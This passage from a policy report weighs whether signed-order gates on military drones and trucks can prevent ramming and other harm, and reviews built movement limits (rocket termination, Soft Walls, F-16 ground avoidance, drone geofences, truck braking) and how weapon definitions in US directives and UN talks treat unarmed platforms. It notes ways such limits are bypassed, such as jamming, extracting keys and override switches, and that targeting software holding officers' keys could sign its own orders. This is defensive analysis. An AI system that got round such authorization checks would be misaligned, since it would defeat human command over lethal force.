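The claim that a warhead gate covers all the harm a vehicle can do applies to every way the vehicle could hurt someone, so one counterexample refutes it. The attacks of 11 September would be enough even if every other case turned out to be doubtful.

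The cases can't show how often people would resort to ramming or added payloads in a force with signed-order gates, because none of the vehicles had such a gate. The record gives some idea of how much harm an attempt can do, but almost none of how likely it is to succeed. Americans chose the R9X to spare bystanders, and the hijackers chose airliners because they could seize them. Neither group was trying to get around a locked warhead. People who find a warhead locked might ram more often than the record suggests, because they have lost the better option, or they might give up.

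The published record is also selective. Reporters hear about a drone that hits an aircraft over a burning city, but probably not about a failed attempt to crash one into a car. Bellingcat's count of 11 covers only strikes that investigators could confirm. A military exercise could produce better figures if one team had to attack realistic targets using drones with locked warheads, and observers recorded every attempt.

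### Where ramming is enough

Weapon designers have good reason to prefer a warhead to ramming. Anduril says it developed the Anvil-M to defeat larger, faster drones more reliably than the original Anvil. Ukraine's Tsyklop interceptor dives on Russian drones from above and explodes, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Ukraine reveals explosive falcon-like UAV that takes out Russian drones*. Even drones that attack by collision often carry explosives. StrategyPage's *German TYTAN Interceptor Drones* reports half a kilogram on each early Ukrainian interceptor and a 1 kg warhead on the 5 kg German one. StrategyPage's *Iraq* (2000) points out that a concrete bomb must hit its target directly to work.

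Much of an explosive's value is that it makes up for poor aim. Suppose a drone's misses scatter around the target in a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ metres both sideways and up and down. The chance that the drone passes within R metres of the target's centre is

P = 1 − e^(−R²/2σ²).

A drone that has to touch a small target might need an R of 0.3 metres, but 3 metres might be enough for one whose fragments can destroy the target from farther away.

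| Aiming error σ | Ramming (R = 0.3 m) | Explosive (R = 3 m) | Advantage of the explosive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.5% | 39% | about 80 times |
| 0.3 m | 39% | nearly 100% | about 2.5 times |

Better guidance therefore reduces the advantage of a warhead, and so reduces the protection gained by locking it. The formula describes a single pass, but a ramming drone that misses can turn around and try again, as the Bumblebees did.

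Accuracy helps little against a target that can withstand the impact, such as a tank, a bridge or a warship. People, radar antennas and aircraft often can't withstand it. A larger vehicle can kill people in a crowd without precise aim, as the truck attacks in Berlin and Stockholm showed.

Forethought worries about a small group that might use a captured force to kill political opponents or frighten crowds off the streets. Few of its targets would be in armoured vehicles, so the objection is weak in this case.

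## Limits on movement that have been built and tested

A gate on a drone's motors and steering could stop it from ramming a target, which a gate on the warhead wouldn't prevent. Engineers have limited the movement of dangerous vehicles since the early days of rocketry, and some of their systems have long track records. But most of these systems guard against breakdowns and mistakes, so a good record doesn't always mean that a system could withstand a determined attempt to bypass it.

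### Rockets that can be destroyed in flight

Launch sites treat even a test rocket that carries only instruments as a danger to every town within its reach, because its fuel and metal can kill people without a warhead. American rules for commercial launches limit the expected number of casualties among the public to one per 10,000 launches, regardless of what the rocket carries.

Large American rockets therefore usually carry a flight termination system. In the traditional version, a range safety officer on the ground tracks the point where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. If that point is about to cross a line drawn on a map, the officer sends a radio command that shuts down the engines or fires explosive charges to split the tanks or casing. When the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, its two solid-fuel boosters flew on, and an officer destroyed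 them about 110 seconds after launch.

A forged command could destroy a rocket, so the receiver has to recognize a genuine one. Early systems responded to a combination of audio tones, which anyone who knew it could send. Later ones use longer secret codes, and a digital successor, the Enhanced Flight Termination System, encrypts its commands. The transmitter and receiver share a secret key, so anyone who extracts it from a receiver can forge commands. Digital signatures avoid this because the drone holds only the public key.

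The command also works the opposite way from a signed order, because the rocket keeps flying unless a genuine command stops it. Jamming the radio would therefore leave it in the air. Some ranges guard against this by fitting test missiles and target drones with a fail-safe mode, which ends the flight if the receiver loses the ground signal for a set time.

Safety officials who depend on signals from a rocket can end up destroying a healthy one when those signals are lost. Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket was on course about four minutes after launch from New Zealand in May 2017 when safety officials lost its tracking data and terminated the flight. After an investigation, the company attributed the loss of data to a contractor's misconfigured ground equipment.

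Newer rockets can terminate themselves. A separate onboard computer uses satellites and motion sensors to check the rocket's position against rules that engineers loaded before launch, and fires the charges if the rocket breaks one. SpaceX began relying on such a system for its Florida launches in February 2017. An attacker has no termination command to forge or jam, but anyone who can change the rules can change where the rocket may fly. A signed-order scheme would therefore put the signature on the file of rules.

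During the first full Starship test, in April 2023, the rocket tumbled out of control and the automatic system fired its charges, but the vehicle held together for roughly another 40 seconds. SpaceX had to strengthen the system before flying again.

Even a prompt termination leaves the wreckage moving. Without air resistance, an object at height h with horizontal speed v falls for √(2h/g) seconds and travels

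d = v√(2h/g)

before it lands. At a height of 2 km and a speed of 300 m/s, the fall takes 20 seconds and covers about 6 km, so the line on the map has to be at least that far from the nearest town. Launch sites get this space by facing an ocean or a desert. A drone over a city has no empty ground to fall on, and blowing it up there might do as much harm as the crash.

### Soft Walls

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a system called Soft Walls to limit where airliners could fly. An airliner's flight computer would store a map of forbidden zones, such as city centres, and push the aircraft away from them. To the pilot, the push would feel like a wind that grew stronger as the aircraft neared a zone.

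In a simplified version of the push, the pilot's steering runs from −1 (a hard turn toward the zone) to +1 (a hard turn away). The computer adds a bias that grows from 0 far from the zone to 2 at the last point where a full turn can still avoid it, and caps the total at +1. If the pilot steers hard toward the zone, a bias of 0.5 makes the turn half as tight, a bias of 1 makes the aircraft fly straight ahead, and a bias of 2 turns it away as hard as it can go. A pilot who is already turning hard away notices no difference.

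Lee's group developed control algorithms for this and tested them in simulation, but no airline put the system into service. Many pilots objected that a captain in an emergency needs every option and that a computer able to block the pilot's commands might cause a crash. Lee replied that no emergency would justify trying to land on Fifth Avenue, and that pilots would keep full control except near a zone, where they would lose as little control as possible. An override switch in the cockpit would have met the pilots' objection, but a hijacker could have used it too.

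Critics also pointed out that an attacker could jam the satellite signals the aircraft uses to find its position. Lee proposed motion sensors as a backup, although their errors grow with time. He had a stronger answer on hacking, because Soft Walls needed no radio link that attackers could break into. Some people wanted controllers on the ground to be able to take over a hijacked airliner, which would require such a link.

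The replies are more convincing on emergencies than on faults in the system itself. If the map or the position is wrong, the wall is in the wrong place and nobody aboard can remove it. Airports near protected sites are another problem. An airliner banking at 30° has a turn radius of about 10 km at 240 m/s, but under 900 metres at a landing speed of 70 m/s. The runways at Washington's Reagan airport are about 2 km from the Pentagon, so a wall thick enough for the faster aircraft would close the airport. The thickness therefore has to depend on speed, which makes the software harder to test.

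Soft Walls has no equivalent of a signed order, because the wall is the same for every aircraft. This makes sense for airliners, which have no reason to fly through central Manhattan. A military drone may need to enter a zone that is usually closed, and a signed order could open that zone to one drone for an hour.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots have accepted a computer that takes over the steering, largely because it does so very late. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on F-16s in 2014, is for pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. Its designers required it first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions.

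The computer continuously calculates the escape it would fly if it took over at that moment, rolling the wings level and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over only when the path is about to lose a set margin above the ground, which is close to the last controllable point. After flying the escape, it returns control to the pilot.

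In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the F-16 went into a dive at more than 1,100 km/h. An instructor in another aircraft shouted at the student to pull up. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft as the student was regaining consciousness. The Air Force later released the cockpit video. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving more than ten pilots.

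These saves show that a computer can take over the steering of a fast aircraft at the last moment and still leave the aircraft able to do its job. They don't show that the computer could stop a deliberate attack. Its map covers terrain but leaves out most buildings, and the pilot can override it with a switch on the control stick. To prevent ramming without authorization, the system would need protected sites added to its map and an override that requires a signed order instead of a switch. The equipment doesn't have to be heavy, since NASA ran a version of the software on a smartphone aboard a small drone.

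### Geofences on small drones

A geofence is software that keeps a drone inside or outside a set area. It compares the drone's position with a stored boundary and prevents takeoff in a forbidden zone or stops the drone at the edge.

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building no-fly zones into its products in 2013, starting with airports. An owner with a good reason to fly in a restricted zone could apply to DJI for something close to an order, an unlocking licence that covered a particular drone, area and period. Many police forces and fire brigades needed these licences, sometimes urgently.

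In January 2025, DJI stopped enforcing the zones in the United States. Its software now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI said that American rules make the operator responsible for a flight, that the FAA doesn't require geofencing, and that waiting for licences had delayed legitimate work. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the change could have a very large effect, particularly among pilots who know little about airspace rules.

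The announcement came four days after the drone collision with the firefighting plane over Los Angeles, so the old system was still in force and did not prevent the accident. A fixed map can't include a restriction that officials impose because of a fire that started that week. To receive new restrictions, the drone needs a connection and a maker who keeps sending updates.

The change also shows how easily a software limit can disappear. DJI removed the gate for a whole country by changing its policy, without altering the drones. People have also bypassed software limits on consumer drones without the manufacturer's permission. A military buyer who wants a movement gate to last would have to control the keys and updates itself.

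In 2018, India's aviation regulator went further and announced "No Permission, No Takeoff", a scheme that requires a signature. An operator requests a flight through a government website. If officials approve, the website issues a digitally signed file that names the drone, the permitted area and the permitted times. The drone verifies the signature before it starts its motors and keeps a log of the flight. This is almost exactly what this report means by a signed-order gate on starting and area, except that it was meant for ordinary civilian flights.

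The scheme started slowly, partly because few drones complied, and India's 2021 drone rules made it a feature the government may require later. It has therefore been little tested on a large scale. It also controls only drones whose builders include it, so a home-built aircraft with an open-source autopilot can take off without permission.

### A separate box that cuts the motors

On most drones the geofence is part of the autopilot, so a fault in the autopilot can disable the geofence too. NASA's Safeguard is a separate device with its own means of finding its position. Dill, Young and Hayhurst, who helped to develop it, described it in a 2016 paper as a safety net for drones whose other software is uncertified.

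The Safeguard device stores zones the drone must stay in, zones it must stay out of and height limits. When the drone gets too close to a boundary, the device first signals the autopilot to turn back or land. If the drone keeps going, the device cuts power to the motors. The designers used mathematical proof to check the boundary calculations, which is feasible because the program is small. NASA flew prototypes on small drones.

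The device has to cut the power before the drone reaches the boundary because the drone keeps moving forward as it falls. At a height of 100 metres and a speed of 20 m/s, the formula for falling rocket debris gives a distance of about 90 metres, so the cut-off line must be at least that far inside the boundary, with more room for wind and errors in position. Flying lower or slower makes more of the area usable.

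Safeguard is the closest of these systems to the small, independent gate that Anderson's rules require. Its main weakness against a hostile owner is that it is an attachment, so someone who can open the drone can remove it unless the motor controllers are built not to run without it. Cutting the motors is also a poor response above a crowd, because the falling drone may hurt the people the boundary was supposed to protect.

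Armed forces are testing similar limits. Saab's *BlueBear successfully demonstrates autonomous containment technology for the RAF* describes CURBER, an 18-month British project to develop containment for groups of drones. Saab's subsidiary BlueBear and the consultancy Frazer-Nash combined their software on two types of drone and flew them to show that each would stay inside a set area, even after a malfunction, and keep clear of the others. Saab calls the demonstration a success but does not give the number of flights, the types of fault or the distances from the boundary. Like Safeguard, the system is meant to contain a drone that malfunctions, and Saab mentions no attempt by a hostile operator to defeat it.

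### Trucks in Berlin and Stockholm

On 19 December 2016, a man shot the driver of a Polish truck and drove the truck into a Christmas market in Berlin. The attack killed 12 people, including the driver he shot, and another victim died of his injuries in 2021. German news organizations, citing investigators, reported that the truck's automatic braking system had stopped it after 70 to 80 metres.

Automatic braking uses radar, often with a camera, to detect an obstacle ahead, then warns the driver and applies the brakes. The European Union had begun requiring it on new heavy trucks a few years earlier to reduce rear-end collisions on motorways. If the reports are right, it cut short a terrorist attack by stopping the truck after 80 metres. Five months earlier, an attacker in Nice had driven a truck through a crowd for nearly two kilometres and killed 86 people. Stopping a truck sooner clearly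 gives an attacker less opportunity to kill, but the streets, crowds and speeds also differed, so the brakes don't account for the whole difference in deaths.

The brakes didn't prevent the attack, and the truck still went through part of the market. Systems of that generation were much better at detecting vehicles than pedestrians, and the rules let a driver override them, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. A driver who knew this could have kept going.

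In April 2017, a man stole a beer truck in Stockholm and drove it down a shopping street, killing five people. The Swedish government then asked its transport administration to work on geofencing with cities and vehicle makers, including Volvo and Scania. In trials, a vehicle held a digital map of zones and lowered its top speed when it entered one. Some hybrids also switched to electric power to reduce noise and fumes.

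The trials showed that the technology works with willing drivers and fleet owners. They did not test it against a thief, who may choose an older truck without the system or try to interfere with the system's positioning. A truck takes about 7 seconds to cover 100 metres at 50 km/h and 51 seconds at 7 km/h. A slow truck can still crush someone, but most people who can walk could get out of its way.

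Map-based speed limiting has since become common in cars. New cars sold in the European Union have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but the driver can override it or switch it off for the trip.

### Authority tied to a map

Maps can also limit where a weapon has authority to attack. Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Lieber Institute, 2026) argues that armies can no longer rely on a person approving each attack, because jamming cuts the link, attacks happen too fast, and an operator who approves targets in a few seconds is barely exercising judgment. Carey wants commanders to decide in advance what a drone may do and where.

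Officers would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and limit how much a drone may decide for itself there for a set time. Each type of drone would have a certified rating. In an empty cell, a suitably rated drone could choose and attack certain kinds of targets. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control. The crew would load the map before launch, so the drone would need no radio message to change its behaviour when it crossed a cell boundary or a cell's time limit expired. On expiry, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

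The proposal resembles the "kill boxes" that armies already use, which are areas of the map that commanders open and close to attack at set times. It would also leave a useful record, because each boundary has an author, a time and an expiry. A signed order would have nearly the same fields, but the Lieber Institute article doesn't include a signature requirement. Without a signature, anyone who can load a map can mark a village as an empty field.

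When satellite signals fail, the drone has to estimate its position from motion sensors, and the estimate drifts. Carey responds that engineers can measure the drift and refuse to certify a drone whose error is too large for the cell. Suppose the error grows by 10 metres a minute. After 20 minutes the drone could be 200 metres from its estimated position, so it should attack only if that position is at least 200 metres inside the boundary. In a cell 1 km square, that leaves a central square 600 metres on each side, or 36 percent of the area.

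People also move, so a cell that was empty when an officer drew it may contain a family an hour later, and the drone's map won't show the change. Shorter time limits reduce the problem, but staff then have to draw and approve more maps.

The cells limit where a drone may attack but not where it may fly, like the box of ground in drone 14's order. In one of Carey's examples, a drone crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory on one trip. The map would prevent it from choosing a target in the village, but keeping it from crashing there would require a boundary that also controlled the motors.

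### The Swedish test

A drone test in Sweden in January 2026 closely resembled Carey's scheme. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report, describes a small drone flying over a test range with software from the Swedish company Scaleout. The drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working radio link but never took over. The headline of the original report, Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), adds that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

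Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes how the software, running on a small onboard computer, recognizes objects in the camera image and uses their apparent size to estimate their distance. An estimate from a single image can be off by up to 5 percent, but averaging over many images brought it to within one or two metres of the target's true position. The software then scores each target and steers toward the highest-scoring one. If the camera loses sight of that target, the drone flies to where it was last seen and searches again.

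Because of this last ability, a gate on approach has to compare the drone's path with the permitted area the whole way. A check that runs only while the target is in the camera's view would not cover the part of the flight when the drone is heading for a remembered position.

The accounts differ in some details and may describe separate flights. Scaleout names a different airframe, the Airolit S1, and lists the targets as a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. InternetUA mentions BAE Systems' ALMA drone, and Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* also uses that name for a demonstration at a BAE event that winter. Neither of Scaleout's pages mentions a map limit, so the map could have been a boundary that the software enforced or a search area that people had marked out.

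The test is good evidence that a small drone can pick a target and attack it inside limits that people set beforehand. None of the accounts describes the drone reaching a boundary and turning back, so the test is weak evidence that the limits would hold. It also provides little evidence about how the drone would perform under jamming. Scaleout's article opens with a drone flying without GPS, but later lists GPS drift among the sources of error, which suggests that at least some flights used satellite positions.

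### Five kinds of limit

These systems limit five different things, and each limit leaves different attacks open.

| Limit on | Built example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | India's signed flight permissions | anything after a permitted start |
| Area | Safeguard, rocket safety lines | targets inside the permitted area |
| Speed or height | Swedish truck trials | slower collisions, which can still kill |
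| Approach to people or objects | truck braking, F-16 ground avoidance | anything the sensors or map miss |
| Continuing without renewed permission | fail-safe termination on test missiles | harm done before the permission lapses |

A limit on starting is the simplest to build, because it needs no sensors and the vehicle stays parked if the start is refused. Cars have the best record with this kind of limit. An engine immobiliser keeps the engine off unless a chip in the key gives the right coded answer. The economists van Ours and Vollaard studied car theft in the Netherlands after immobilisers became compulsory on new cars, and estimated that the devices reduced it by about 40 percent. Unlike most of the evidence on movement limits, this comes from real criminals trying to get past the device. But an immobiliser checks only the key, so it doesn't stop a thief who takes both the truck and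 the key from the driver.

A limit on approach is harder to enforce than a limit on area because it requires knowing where everyone else is, not just where the vehicle is. Speed and height limits need only simple sensors, and they make an area limit work better by shortening the distance a vehicle travels after something cuts its power.

Renewed permission is the only one of the five that lets people change their minds during the flight without having to reach the vehicle, because they can just stop sending renewals. After the last renewal, a drone flying at 50 m/s can cover another 500 metres on a ten-second permission and 3 km on a sixty-second one. But shorter permissions are more likely to lapse by accident. If a transmitter sends one renewal every second and half are lost at random, a half-hour flight has a better than even chance of at least one ten-second gap, which would end an authorized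 mission. A sixty-second gap would almost never happen by chance, although an enemy with a jammer could easily cause one.

In the radio-based version of the European Train Control System, which railways already use, a control centre sends each train a "movement authority" that states how far it may go. The onboard computer works out when the train must begin braking to stop in time, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. Each message carries a cryptographic code made with a secret key that the train and the control centre share, and the railway can set trains to brake if valid messages stop arriving. This is about as close as any working system gets to requiring authorisation for every metre a vehicle moves. This is easier with trains because they can't leave the track and, unlike aircraft, can usually stop safely.

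Of these limits, only Soft Walls, the Swedish trials and the immobiliser were designed from the start with a hostile person in mind. The train system and the rocket commands have to resist forged messages, but they were designed on the assumption that the people on board or at the launch site want the safeguards to work. India's scheme is the only one here that uses a digital signature to permit a flight.

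Nearly all the limits people have accepted can be overridden. An F-16 pilot has a switch, a truck driver can press the accelerator, a train crew can isolate faulty equipment, and DJI issued licences for its zones before it stopped enforcing them. As with collision avoidance, switching the limit off is the step that should need a signed order. A fighter pilot in trouble can't wait for three officers to sign, and an airline captain would object for the same reason. A drone has nobody aboard to save, so it can have a stricter lock. Its owners mainly risk losing the aircraft and hurting people underneath.

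## What official rules count as a weapon

Engineers could fit a movement gate to almost any drone, but armed forces rarely pay for a safeguard that no rule requires. Most rules on military autonomy apply only to weapons. A cargo truck has no warhead, so these rules may not cover it, even when someone orders it to ram a checkpoint.

### Unarmed platforms in the US directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapons issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development. A similar panel must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency, but Congress must then be told, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

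The directive does not apply to "unarmed platforms", whether a person or software controls them. It also excludes unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines, cyber capabilities, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system.

The directive's glossary has no entry for "unarmed platform". For "weapon system", it refers the reader to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines one as a combination of one or more weapons with the equipment, people and means of delivery they need. That definition depends on the word "weapon", which the glossary doesn't define either.

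### When a truck becomes a weapon system

A lawyer could classify the truck by its equipment and call it an unarmed platform whatever its orders, because it carries crates and no weapon. The timing of the reviews supports this reading, because they take place before anyone has given the vehicle an order. A truck that the Army buys for cargo never reaches the reviewers, and the directive has no step that would send it to them if a unit later found another use for it.

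Another lawyer could classify the truck as a weapon by what it does. Two passages in the directive fit this reading, but both apply only to weapon systems, so they can't show that the truck is one. The first covers "kinetic" force by weapon systems, and a deliberate collision is plainly kinetic force. The second, in the glossary, defines an autonomous weapon system as "a weapon system that" can "select and engage targets" without further help from an operator. A truck whose software looks for enemy vehicles and drives into them can do that.

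The most sensible compromise is to classify a vehicle by its purpose. Anduril sells the Anvil drone to hit other drones, and hardly anyone would call it unarmed just because it carries no explosive. A truck that a unit reprograms to ram things has likewise become a weapon. If a lieutenant sends an ordinary supply truck at a barricade once in an emergency, the truck is probably still an unarmed platform under the directive.

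Even when a ramming vehicle counts as a weapon system, it may not need the senior review. The directive exempts supervised systems that hit objects rather than people to defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, and many drone interceptors fit that description. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. An official who relied on the Pentagon photo caption that calls the Anvil "non-kinetic" could wrongly apply this second exemption to it.

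The directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get input from the operator. A loitering munition could meet this requirement by abandoning its target, but the directive does not specify where the munition should go next.

### Drones that a pilot steers into the target

The directive gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples of manually guided ones. Many attack drones in Ukraine work similarly, with a pilot who watches the video and steers the drone until impact, sometimes through an optical fibre that serves as the wire. If these drones count as manually guided munitions, the directive would not cover them.

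But its statement of purpose includes "armed platforms that are remotely operated", and Human Rights Watch (2023) counts remotely operated armed drones among the semi-autonomous weapons it covers. The answer depends on whether a hand-flown attack drone counts as a munition or a platform, and it clearly fits both descriptions.

Software can also move a drone from one category to another. The directive classes munitions that home in on a target after an operator has selected it as semi-autonomous, which includes a drone with automatic guidance for the last kilometre. If the operator supplies only a type of target, the drone becomes autonomous, because under the glossary a class of objects, or even one model of tank, is not a "specific target group". An American drone ordered to find propane tanks, like the one Ukrainian specialists described in Zaporizhzhia, would be autonomous.

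The directive's exclusion for manual control makes sense because the policy is meant mainly to keep software from attacking the wrong thing, and a person flying a drone by hand chooses the target until the end. A signed-order gate is meant to prevent unauthorized use, including by a deserter who steals a drone and flies it by hand. A scheme that copied the directive's exclusions would miss that attack, which is one of the simplest.

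### An update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an update by early December, though it may have issued one privately. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days, so Congress should know if there was one. Unless a new version has replaced it, the 2023 text still applies, including its exclusions.

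The memorandum doesn't mention unarmed platforms, so the Pentagon can decide whether to keep excluding them. It does require the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Designing a vehicle to require signed orders would be one way to do this.

The memorandum also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. This would bar a manufacturer from holding the keys if it could refuse to unlock a drone, as DJI could in its no-fly zones.

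A wider definition of a weapon would add restrictions, but the Pentagon has lately been moving toward fewer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reconsider earlier restraints.

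### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting the elements of a possible agreement. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of technological components and "one or more weapons" that finds, chooses and attacks a target without a person carrying out those steps. A system still counts if a person has set the type of target in advance, or if it damages only objects.

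A one-way attack drone fits this easily, with the warhead as the weapon and the rest as components. The cargo truck has components but no weapon, unless the truck itself is one, and the draft does not define "weapon". If the crates include explosives with their own timer and no connection to the steering, a lawyer could argue that they are not functionally integrated with the truck, even though the two together would serve an attacker's purpose.

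Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks for systems that do count. Drone 14's order contained much the same limits. States should also keep the system's "operation" within a defined perimeter. Operation presumably includes flying, so this could limit where the system may move as well as where it may attack. The draft doesn't specify how the machine should check who set the perimeter.

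The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the agreed text was still not public the next day. Later that month UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that negotiators had dropped a requirement for a person to check the target before a strike. If they changed that, they may also have changed the phrase about "one or more weapons". The December draft is therefore better evidence of what states were considering than of what they agreed.

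In another United Nations transcript, Turkey discusses autonomous functions that stay within limits a person has already authorized, such as navigation. Leaving navigation out of the rules would matter little for a bomber, which still has to release something, but it would exclude most of the attack for a vehicle that rams. Turkey also says that the text's references to human control should not be read as requiring constant, direct control in every phase. A signed-order gate fits that reading, because a person can set the limits once and the device can enforce them.

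The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants broader rules. In a working paper for the September session, it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". Because of the word "used", the ban could cover a machine built for another purpose, as long as it counts as an autonomous weapon.

A Review Conference in Geneva, planned for 16 to 20 November, then had to decide what to do with the experts' work. It ended a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" instead. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and leave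 its legal status until the end.

JURIST also cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that support or are open to a binding agreement. Those states don't necessarily want it to cover ramming vehicles. Any government that wants a broader definition has two years to propose one, but a single state can block it under the consensus rule.

### Fuze standards and system safety

The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, covers only the fuze and the chain of smaller explosives that leads to the main charge, so it does not apply to a vehicle without a fuze. A loitering munition can meet the standard and still dive into the wrong person, because the standard has no requirements for where the munition flies.

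MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, applies to military systems with or without weapons. Engineers list the hazards, rate each one by how bad the result could be and how likely it is, and combine the two ratings into a level of risk. The higher that level, the more senior the official who must accept the risk. Any hazard that could kill a person gets the highest of the four severity ratings, so a driverless truck that could hit a pedestrian gets the same severity rating as a shell that could explode in storage.

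The standard also ranks the ways to deal with a hazard. Engineers should first try to design it out, then reduce it through the design, then add a safety device, then add warnings, and rely on training and procedures last. A movement gate is a safety device, so it ranks above an instruction to be careful. Software that controls dangerous machinery with no chance for anyone to step in also needs the most thorough analysis and testing. A small separate brake controller might reduce how much of that work the truck's main driving program needs.

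System safety rules come closer than the other rules to covering everything a vehicle can do, since the Pentagon's 2007 guide for uncrewed systems lists collisions as mishaps.

The weakness of MIL-STD-882E is that it deals with accidents, which it calls mishaps and defines by unintentional death, injury or damage. When a rogue operator drives a truck into a crowd, the deaths are intentional, so a strict reader would say no mishap has occurred. Engineers could reply that the truck's owner never intended them. Under the Department of Defense directive, weapon designers are already supposed to consider "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Extending this to a disloyal operator would take only a few words, but the engineering is harder, because that operator has a valid password and knows the vehicle well.

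### Legal review of a new use

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

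"Method" is a broader term than "weapon". The Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews covers the way a force uses a weapon, as well as changes that give an existing weapon a new function. An army that adopts a kit for bolting explosives to cargo trucks has a new weapon to review, and a standard procedure for ramming checkpoints with unmodified trucks is arguably a new method. A single improvised order is unlikely to trigger a review, because the state has not adopted anything.

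That order is still subject to the laws of war. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which includes collisions as well as shelling. The commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm. The gap is in the rules for checking machines before anyone uses them.

National definitions can be narrower than the Red Cross's. A 2011 US Air Force instruction on legal reviews defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure, destroy or damage, and expressly excluded launch platforms, including aircraft. This definition works for drone 14, because lawyers can review the bomb and ignore the aircraft. It fits a one-way attack drone badly, since the drone is an aircraft but doesn't launch anything.

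The GGE on LAWS draft has a more useful test for modifications. Under it, states should review a change that significantly affects how a system handles targets, or that alters its "anticipated effects". Fitting a jet engine to a one-way attack drone could trigger a review on the second ground, because it multiplies the energy of the crash. The test applies only to systems that already count as lethal autonomous weapons, so a faster engine for the cargo truck would not trigger it.

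Passing a legal review wouldn't mean the vehicle requires a signed order, either. The lawyers assess whether the law permits the weapon, and a moving truck isn't illegal in itself. Their review doesn't normally cover whether the truck can detect an order from the wrong person.

### Counting the commanding software

In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, propose a different way to widen the definition. They point out that the directive defines autonomy by the ability to select and engage targets, which the drone itself need not have. Software in a command post can combine reports from many sensors, choose a target and assign a drone to it. Bondar and Mande want the directive to treat that software as an autonomous weapon system if it can do all this without further human intervention.

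They argue that drones now carry out about 80 percent of both sides' strike missions in Ukraine, and that a single attack by a hand-flown drone can require three to six people. Only software could coordinate thousands of drones. If the rules cover only the drone, the software that selects targets may not be reviewed.

The proposal would help with some vehicles that have no warhead. If software chose a checkpoint and sent a truck to ram it, the directive would cover the software even if it didn't cover the truck. The proposal would not help when a person steers the truck by remote control, and it would not put a lock on the truck. The lock works only if the commanding software cannot sign orders itself. If the planning software that filled in drone 14's order had also held the three officers' keys, it could have signed the order without their approval.

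CSIS would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries for a drone unit. Such a broad rule could also burden the senior reviewers. The directive requires a new approval when an approved weapon's algorithms change substantially, and software makers issue updates far more often than armies buy new munitions. Bondar and Mande want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, so they presumably want a lighter process.

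Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

### Weapons or effects

Definitions tied to weapons let officials know in advance what to review. Three senior officials can examine a new munition but not every truck. With a clear category, units also know which equipment needs guarded storage and special training. If the same label applied to bulldozers, people would soon stop taking it seriously.

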